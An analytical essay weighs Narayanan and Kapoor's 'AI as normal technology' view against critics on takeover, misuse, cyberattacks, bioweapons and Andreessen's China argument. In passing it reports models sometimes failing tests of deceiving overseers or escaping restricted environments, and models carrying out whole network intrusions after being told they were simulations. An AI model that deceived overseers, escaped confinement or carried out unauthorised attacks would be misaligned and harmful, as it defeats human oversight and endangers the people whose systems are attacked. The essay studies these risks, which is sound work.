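Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking begins with the words "if AI is normal technology", and they have gradually said more about when that would stop being true. In the 2025 guide, they argued that their framework would hold even under recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, because many limits on AI come from outside it, from laws, institutions and the pace of real-world experiments. In a footnote, they conceded that the "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this would be more likely if someone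 achieved such self-improvement.

Two months later they published a statement with *AI 2027* authors and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or lost its usefulness if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

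The two camps disagree about how likely that is. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035, so by their forecasts the framework will probably fail within the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least 50 years people will outperform the best AI in many jobs. They think nobody can build strong AGI purely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the outside world.

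In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their critics that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic. But they doubt that people will give such a system enough power to cause a catastrophe.

All the signatories expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that forecast has already failed. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, mostly after a single prompt. Mathematics is a special case because it needs no laboratory, but even the pessimists had not expected this so soon.

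In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said openly that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, but that he wasn't losing sleep over it. Recursive self-improvement could mean a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps those that work, which he regards as an old technique. It could also mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who do AI research, which he considers a long way off.

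He also doubts that self-improvement would quickly bring superintelligence. An AI might propose a cure for cancer, but clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years. No intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors grow too fast. He expects many tasks to have limits like this and thinks people are already near them.

These limits would slow the benefits of AI much more than they would slow an attack by AI, because a hostile system would not wait for a clinical trial. The AI Futures Project also expects a superintelligent AI to get around some external obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

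Narayanan sees the gravest outcome of even very capable AI as political. He said that if AIs came to own companies and to hire and fire people, the consequences for human dignity and democratic government would be catastrophic even if the AIs were perfectly aligned. He wants laws and politics to prevent that world, and he objects to safety work that accepts it and hopes for alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be able to automate most cognitive work eventually. They disagree with their critics about how long that will take and how much control people will keep. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a human can, which leaves out both of these questions.

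Someone who finds Narayanan and Kapoor mostly convincing may still rank takeover first. Suppose such a person thinks their framework has an 80 percent chance of being right, but gives strong AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a 10 percent chance of taking over if it does. The risk of takeover is then 2 percent, and its expected loss on the earlier scale is 20, compared with 3.5 for rising inequality.

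### Early tests of the condition

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did, human abilities at these tasks would be further from the limit of what is possible than Narayanan and Kapoor think. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events are already proving both predictions wrong.

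This is premature for forecasting. The post cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20 percent. The institute projected that models would match the best forecasters by mid-2027. Even that would not refute the prediction that AI won't clearly beat trained forecasters.

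On persuasion, the post cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in debates. But people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to other tests, in which participants donated at most a £20 bonus to charity.

Whether AI can do AI research bears more directly on the condition. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents soon dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and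 never really changed course afterwards.

The agents also managed their resources badly. R&D World reports that each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget. One declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewing software had rejected the paper again. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours unused.

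This is useful evidence, but it comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a well-known stake in the answer, though they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. Better software around the models might improve the results, and OpenAI has since released two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

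In the July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great discoveries. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but reported that Claude was far ahead by the end. The proof makes Narayanan's doubts about AI creativity hard to maintain, at least for mathematics.

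His doubts about self-improvement are better supported. He expects AI to advance fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof. A computer can't check whether a research idea deserves another week of work, and the agents in the experiment kept misjudging this. Developers could still speed up AI research considerably through the parts that computers can check, such as making models run faster.

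Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit research organization, that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement as well as the pace of adoption. If agents begin to pass tests like the one on unpublished papers, in larger samples and without human guidance, that will be strong evidence against the condition that the founders' ranking depends on.

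## Narayanan and Kapoor on misuse: strengthen defenses or restrict models

Slow adoption may give institutions time to adapt to AI, but it doesn't stop criminals from misusing it. In their May 2026 essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the danger from misuse depends on the offense-defense balance and on how well society prepares.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a separate argument about misuse. They think that the danger is real, but that governments and companies should mostly defend against it where attacks arrive: in inboxes, in company networks and at the firms that sell laboratory materials.

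### What a model can't tell about its user

Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, and illustrated it a year later with phishing. An attacker trying to get into a large company searches employees' social media for people who have posted personal details, writes each of them a convincing email and then uses the passwords they give away. Some of these steps are also part of legitimate work, since recruiters read people's profiles and marketing departments write persuasive emails. The attacker can ask a model for each piece separately and keep the overall plan in a separate program, so the model never receives information about their purpose.

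A model strict enough to stop this attacker would also refuse legitimate requests from a marketing department. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The model could judge requests better if it knew more about its users, for example from their search history. But it would then hold a lot of private data that someone could steal, and giving it that data would go against the security practice of giving each program only the access it needs.

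Narayanan and Kapoor think a model's refusals put off casual attackers, but they expect more from filters that catch suspicious mail, browsers that block fake websites, operating systems that keep intruders out and employees who can recognize a scam. These defenses developed against human attackers, and most work the same way when a model wrote the email.

The phishing example assumes that the attacker plans the attack and the model supplies parts of it. In tests from 2026, models ran whole attacks by themselves for many hours, which gave them plenty of evidence that they were breaking into a network. But models still can't tell whether they have permission, because companies pay security firms to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and those firms use the same methods as thieves. When the Claude models broke into real systems, testers had told them that everything was simulated,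 and a criminal can tell a model the same thing.

A developer can partly solve this outside the model by checking who its customers are and giving a more permissive version only to vetted security firms. These measures don't work for an open-weight model, which an attacker can run without dealing with the developer.

### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies, such as export controls on chips, licenses for developers and bans on open-weight models, limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could make these policies work for long. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and even the best models cost little by a state's standards. Like Barnett, they expect cheaper training to make controls harder to enforce. Criminals can also ignore licensing rules.

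They also think nonproliferation would do harm while it lasted. If only a few companies may sell powerful models, a huge number of applications will depend on each one, and a single flaw could expose them all. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Safety research would suffer too, because only those companies' employees could study the best models in depth.

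Narayanan and Kapoor worry most that restricting models would fail suddenly. Someone might leak a model's weights or find a much cheaper way to train one, and a society that had relied on keeping such models scarce would have few other protections. As an invented example, if each company with a dangerous model had a 3 percent chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak within five years would be 78 percent with ten such companies (1 − 0.97^50) and 26 percent with two (1 − 0.97^10).

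Supporters of nonproliferation can cite this calculation to argue that their policy makes a leak far less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a one-in-four chance of a leak is too high for a country's main defense, and that a leak will do more damage if nobody has prepared for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. In practice this means early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and incentives for software developers to use AI to find flaws in their own products. It also means protecting the free press and fair labor markets.

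Nonproliferation would therefore be a bad sole defense, but these arguments are weaker against combining it with other defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions draw attention away from other defenses and deprive defenders of good tools. They are right about the tools, at least in software, where the people who fix flaws need the same abilities as the people who exploit them. Their point about attention is a guess about politics and could be wrong, because a government alarmed enough to restrict models may also pay for better security.

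### Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but thinks AI is abnormally dangerous. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) counts their original essay among the best things he has read about AI. He writes that technologies normally produce bubbles and monopolies, and that contests between offense and defense, like the one between locks and lockpicks, normally settle down without destroying the world.

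Thompson then asks what happens if they are wrong. He notes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. But Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60 percent chance that AI will be building better versions of itself by 2028.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, Thompson also thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't foresee. He gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples and expects more fields to follow. He argues that if AI is abnormal in this way, the government has to make "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

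Narayanan and Kapoor say that three features make an intervention extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects and not harm that has occurred. This is harder to justify when a milder policy would also work.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on the company that made it and on its honest users, although a criminal would have done the damage.
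- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

These are matters of degree. An emergency order blocking a model's release would have all three features, while a licensing law passed by Congress would lack the third. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips a modest step. They also see some value in a rumored order under which companies would voluntarily have models tested before release, because it would give defenders more time to prepare.

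### Uranium, encryption and bug-finding software

Narayanan and Kapoor cite nuclear nonproliferation as an extraordinary policy that partly worked. It took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI. Advanced chips come closest, but running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it did.

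To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to grow. They ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop, and whether they would accept government approval for every new model or limits on researchers moving abroad. AI also won't be the last digital technology that criminals find useful, so Narayanan and Kapoor fear the government would end up with permanent power over what people may build and publish.

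Narayanan and Kapoor cite US restrictions on encryption as an example of restrictions that proved to be a mistake. The government feared that encryption would help criminals communicate, so it imposed export controls and proposed that all encryption include a back door for the authorities. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software. Court rulings and policy changes eventually ended these restrictions, and online shopping and banking now depend on encryption.

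Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a counterexample, in which terrorists' use of dynamite helped the FBI expand its surveillance and the public accepted the expansion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's closest precedent is bug-finding software. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Such tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them for free. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why language models need extraordinary rules if society coped with superhuman bug-finding before. They admit that the early internet was painful, when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

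Encryption is an easy case for Narayanan and Kapoor because its main use is to protect people. Fuzzers, which test software automatically, are a fairer comparison, but they only find flaws. A skilled person still had to turn a flaw into a working attack and then find a way through the rest of the network. If a model can do all of that, society's success in coping with fuzzers is much less reassuring.

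The precedents also don't refute Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities, because the maker of a fuzzer knows what it is for. But that point doesn't by itself justify restrictions, since a regulator can't restrict a model over an ability nobody has noticed. Somebody has to test the model first, and Narayanan and Kapoor already favor warning defenders about what such tests find.

The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case may be political. They concede that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies requires only the president. If Congress never pays for better defenses, the choice may be between flawed restrictions and very little protection. They answer that the country has to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, to handle future technologies.

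### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a month before the essay came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The model also produced 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, access under a program called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software first.

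In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS urges policymakers to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk that needs urgent action.

Kapoor is calmer. In the May essay, he and Narayanan write that language models are a real improvement in finding flaws, but that tools developed over decades were already far better at it than any unaided human. They call Glasswing important but insufficient. They say restricting a model may help briefly, but open-weight models follow within months. In their view, the organizations most at risk are schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which need experts and AI tools to test their systems, and rewards for people who report flaws.

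Kapoor's comparison with earlier tools fits part of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, but it also found a real jump in the ability to exploit them, about seven months ahead of the trend. Fuzzers never had that ability, so the comparison explains the model's skill at finding flaws but not its more worrying skill at exploiting them.

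Kapoor was right that the restriction would be brief. On June 9, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

### A hardened network, broken into for $168

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that models can now carry out a whole attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much better protected network for a fictional company doing sensitive research, and did not deliberately include a way to break in.

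The models were given a network connection but no login, and they had to gain administrator control of the research systems. The table combines results from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
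| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have only about a one in twenty chance of achieving them. Both Astra models also did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses about the systems and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations.

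The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let the models reach parts of the network that AISI had meant to protect. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. It ran automatic security software, but nobody monitored it or responded to alarms.

That last gap matters most for Narayanan and Kapoor, because detection and response are among the defenses they want to strengthen. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as saying that the latest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. The NCSC expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection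 helps only if they respond in time.

Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, describes simulated attacks in which testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly isolated them, but the government organization failed to act on its own security alerts. Defenses of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor want can therefore stop an intruder who is already inside, but only if someone acts on the warnings.

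The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar hacking ability during 2027, so a hospital has perhaps a year to prepare for attackers whose access to a model no developer can cut off. Models were only beginning to beat the weakly defended network eight months before the December test, so a security plan can become outdated in less time than many public bodies take to approve a budget.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

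Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the new vulnerabilities, about the same share as before.

But if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total grows, they exploit more flaws. At 1.4 percent in both years, they would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean twice as much damage, because criminals might use one flaw against thousands of companies and another only once.

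On November 3, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

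This gives some support both to strengthening defenses and to restricting models. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that familiar weaknesses call for familiar defenses, and the NCSC gives the same advice. In November, in *Cyber chief*, it blamed the country's exposure on "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment in resilience. But cheap open models, whose release Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously encourage, have also helped the attackers. An American ban would have done little about this, because the best open models are Chinese.

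Fixing flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. By November, according to VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 AI-found flaws as fixed, and another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4 percent of the total.

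If they made all these fixes in the seven months after April, they fixed about 31 flaws a month, and at that rate the rest would take 13 years. They will probably get faster, and some repairs may be missing from the ledger. Large organizations already fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched over a thousand in a month.

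A fix also protects only those who install it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from flaws that were already public but not yet widely patched. The NCSC now wants organizations to patch internet-connected systems within hours.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders because defenders can't yet use it as freely. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggle to keep pace (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders have reason to be cautious, since a hospital that lets an AI agent change its own systems may have to stop treating patients if the agent crashes them, while a thief loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's network.

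Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption also applies to defenders. Careful institutions take years to trust a new tool, while attackers can use tools they trust much less. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that advances in finding flaws tended to favor defenders and that restrictions would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". Their own theory gives a reason to expect the balance to change, at least for several years.

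Restricting models would not necessarily solve the problem. At 31 fixes a month, holding back a model for another six months would allow time to fix fewer than 200 flaws. A delay is useful only if somebody pays maintainers and hospitals to work faster while it lasts, so restricting models and strengthening defenses depend on each other more than Thompson's argument with Narayanan and Kapoor suggests.

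### Biological weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that terrorists will probably find some use for AI in making biological weapons. But they deny that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk any more than an internet risk, because much of the information is already online. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. So they want companies that sell synthetic biological material to screen orders better, governments to track dangerous materials, and trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

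How well this works depends on which steps AI makes easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 20 percent chance of working out what to do, a 10 percent chance of getting the materials and a 10 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The chance of getting through all three steps is 0.2 percent. If AI raises the first figure to 80 percent and leaves the other two unchanged, the overall chance quadruples to 0.8 percent. To offset that increase, screening would have to cut the chance of getting the materials from 10 percent to 2.5 percent.

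Narayanan and Kapoor can be right about where to put the barriers and still understate how much AI adds to the risk. Governments would have to strengthen the later barriers about as fast as AI weakens the earlier ones. If AI can also guide a beginner through laboratory work, governments would have to do even more.

For this reason, a written exam is a poor test of their claim. A model might greatly improve a beginner's answers about biology without making the beginner any better in a laboratory. A better test would have beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Even then, a small benefit from one year's models would be weak evidence about the next year's.

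The case for restricting models is stronger in biology than in software. Security teams have to find flaws to fix them, so a model that won't look for flaws hurts defenders. But a company can screen orders for dangerous biological material without a chatbot that teaches strangers how to use it. Removing a narrow set of dangerous knowledge from public models would inconvenience some researchers, but developers could give them separate access. Narayanan and Kapoor count such removal as nonproliferation, which they oppose with limited exceptions. Biology seems like a good candidate for an exception, because nobody can repair the damage from an epidemic as quickly as a company can patch software.

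### Whether misuse moves up their ranking

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ranked misuse, along with the other potentially catastrophic risks, below systemic harms such as inequality. But they also worried more about people using AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare, undermining democracy or exploitative business than about an uncontrollable superintelligence, so they already ranked misuse above takeover. They have not announced a new order of risks since.

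The May 2026 essay strengthens the case for dealing with misuse first, because slow adoption delays the systemic harms but not the attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor call investment in resilience "the urgent priority" if restrictions gain only a few months. A government that followed their advice would probably fund security for hospitals and power grids before it spent anything on the slower harms, which they consider more important overall.

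Someone who ranks risks by how hard they are to reverse could still put the systemic ones first, because most organizations recover from a cyberattack, while a democracy in decline may not recover for decades. An epidemic that killed millions would be an exception, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how likely one is.

Misuse could also lead to the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. They warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures. After a bad enough attack, a frightened public might accept emergency controls over AI that it would otherwise have refused.

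## Andreessen: a Chinese lead as the greatest risk

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Andreessen accepts that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI, and he wants to stop them with better defenses. But of the five common fears he discusses in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he considers only misuse real. He then adds a sixth danger, Chinese dominance in AI, and ranks it above the others.

Andreessen wrote his essay with politicians in mind. He told an interviewer that a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington (Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

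### Five common fears

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error", because AI isn't alive and can't want anything. This is a poor answer, as the boat-racing program showed. He also asks what observation would prove the fear wrong and how anyone would know that danger was near. Those were fair questions in 2023, but researchers have since built tests of whether models deceive their overseers or break out of a restricted environment, and models sometimes fail them.

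Andreessen spends much of the rest of his answer comparing worried researchers to an apocalyptic cult. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, doesn't expect AI to kill everyone either, but complains that Andreessen insults his opponents instead of answering them. Jacobs also notices that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but treats it as mere code when describing its dangers.

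The next fear is that hate speech and misinformation from AI will ruin society. Andreessen argues that controlling them would be worse, because once any rule against speech exists, officials and activists keep extending it to whatever they dislike. He says he watched this happen to social media. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thinks the rules on what it may say will matter far more than the rules for social media did. He therefore sees censorship as the greater systemic risk, and it also worries Sacks.

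Andreessen relies on standard economics for his argument about jobs. When a machine makes a product cheaper, customers spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to make. Wages rise too, because workers who produce more are worth more to employers. The employment figures of 2026 are mostly consistent with his view, except perhaps for young workers.

He then applies the same reasoning to AI that can do all human work, where it is much weaker. If an AI can do any job for a dollar an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person more. Prices would also fall, perhaps to almost nothing, as Andreessen predicts. But people who live on wages could still lose out to people who own the machines.

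Andreessen rejects the fear that AI will worsen inequality, arguing that companies make the most money by selling to everyone. His example is Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper models. He says AI companies likewise already give away excellent chatbots, and customers get most of the benefit. He blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he thinks government rules keep technology out. Yet he also mentions that Tesla made Elon Musk the richest man in the world, which shows that a product can reach millions of people while its owner becomes far richer than they are.

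Andreessen says there is "no question" that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks a ban would fail because AI is only math and code, and that enforcing one would take a world government that monitored every computer. Hacking, theft and bioterrorism are already crimes, so he would enforce the existing laws and use AI for defense. He is sure this would make the world much safer than it is today. The backlog of unfixed software flaws in 2026 suggests that defense won't be so easy, and prosecuting someone who has already started an epidemic would do little to limit the harm.

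### The argument for putting China first

Andreessen's argument about China has four steps, although he leaves the third mostly implicit:

1. The Chinese government sees AI "as a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop".
2. It will spread this use of AI abroad, through the 5G networks it supplies, the loans of its Belt and Road program and consumer apps such as TikTok.
3. Whichever country leads in AI will set the terms on which the rest of the world uses it.
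4. Slowing AI down at home therefore helps China.

He concludes that the United States should copy Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." He says companies, scientists and governments should work together to make Western AI dominant everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

Andreessen gives no probability for a Chinese victory and doesn't say how bad it would be compared with an engineered pandemic, for example. His ranking also depends on dismissing the risk of AI takeover, because it matters little who wins the race if the winner can't control what it has built.

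Andreessen told Fortune (2023) that once he brought up China in Washington, he had "a completely different conversation", in which people said that American technology companies needed to succeed. They may have found his argument convincing. Their response also makes China a very useful subject for an investor who opposes regulation.

### Two objections to regulation

Andreessen argues that regulation would help China by slowing American companies down. He also objects that it would help the largest of those companies shut out competitors, borrowing a story economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while bootleggers liked it because it let them sell illegal alcohol without legal competition. In his analogy, the Baptists are the people who fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are the heads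 of big AI companies who would profit if the government licensed only a few developers.

Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the same banks became much larger.

This danger, which economists call regulatory capture, is real. A license that costs $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million but only 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. Lawmakers can, however, avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers. In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), Andreessen attacks SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He imagines someone who releases a model as a spare-time project and becomes liable years later, when a nuclear plant that uses it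 melts down. But the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which rules out nearly all spare-time projects. His objection applies much better to large companies that release open models, such as Meta, where he sits on the board.

The two objections also don't support each other well. The biggest American companies build the best American models, so a law that protected them from start-ups wouldn't obviously help China, while the companies would have little reason to lobby for a law that slowed them down and did help China. Andreessen can reply that companies without competitors get lazy, but that would take time, and he describes the race with China as urgent.

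### Slowing AI as "a form of murder"

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, which TechRadar quotes, gives another reason not to slow AI down. It says AI could prevent many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". He argues that slowing AI down therefore causes deaths that it would have prevented, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder".

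Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. The second question is harder for Andreessen. If delaying a useful AI is murder, then rushing a dangerous one to market should be murder too, and someone has to compare the deaths each would cause. Andreessen treats the answer as obvious in his manifesto, but Barnett later tried to make the comparison.

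The manifesto also shows that Andreessen's opposition to slowing down AI doesn't depend on China. If Beijing agreed to a pause that American inspectors could verify, the fear of falling behind would mostly disappear, but he would still object because he believes delay causes deaths.

### The ranking from 2024 to 2026

In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, his firm's other founder, called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups. This doesn't contradict Andreessen's earlier ranking, which was of risks to the world. They also treated American supremacy in technology as a top political issue.

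DeepSeek's R1 model complicated Andreessen's position in January 2025. He posted on X that it was "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. He also called the model "a profound gift to the world", because anyone could download it. By that October, Anjney Midha, a partner at his firm, was calling open-source AI "China's game right now" and a problem for the United States (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'*).

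In the January 2026 interview on The a16z Show, Andreessen saw a "very good case" that the United States and China were in a new cold war, but added that trade made the situation more complicated. The Soviet Union exported little besides wheat, oil and weapons, whereas American manufacturers depend on Chinese parts. China needs American customers, because losing them could cause mass unemployment and lead to the unrest that its government fears most.

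He also worried less about federal AI laws than he had two years earlier, when he feared "ruinous" ones. He now thought the risk very low, because neither party wanted to do anything that would stop the country from beating China. His main concern about regulation was now the states, which had about 1,200 AI bills among them, some from Republicans. He conceded that a failed attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had gone too far.

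A month later, in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he said that the world would end up running on either American or Chinese AI, and that it was very important which. He said Chinese developers test their models on Marxism and the thought of Xi Jinping, and that he wanted his grandchildren to learn from American models. But he now also thought that open-source AI might win instead and belong to neither country. In the 1990s, several companies made a lot of money from their own versions of the Unix operating system. Then Linux, which is free, wiped out that business, and nearly everyone benefited.

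This is the biggest change since 2023. If open models became a common platform like Linux, a Chinese company could build the best one without China "winning" in the sense Andreessen originally feared.

In June 2026, Andreessen spoke at CSIS, a Washington think tank. His firm's summary of the conversation, Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), covers competition with China but puts more emphasis on domestic obstacles. It reports his view that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and limits on infrastructure. He had supported the same policy for three years, but the reason he emphasized had shifted from China toward domestic rules.

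Two weeks before that conversation, the US government had put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls. According to the National Committee on United States–China Relations, this was the first time the government had controlled a leading model and not just the chips that models run on. It later lifted the controls. Andreessen had supported Trump's campaign, partly because he disliked the Biden administration's AI policy. Masnick, a critic of Andreessen, wrote on the website Techdirt that month that Trump was now the one shutting AI down, and that the investors had really wanted access and power.

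### How close China is

The comparison of open and closed models showed that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than a year. Brookings, another Washington think tank, says the American lead covers mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks for agents.

China has done this with much less money. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure per company. Brookings attributes the difference partly to American export controls on chips and partly to a shortage of capital.

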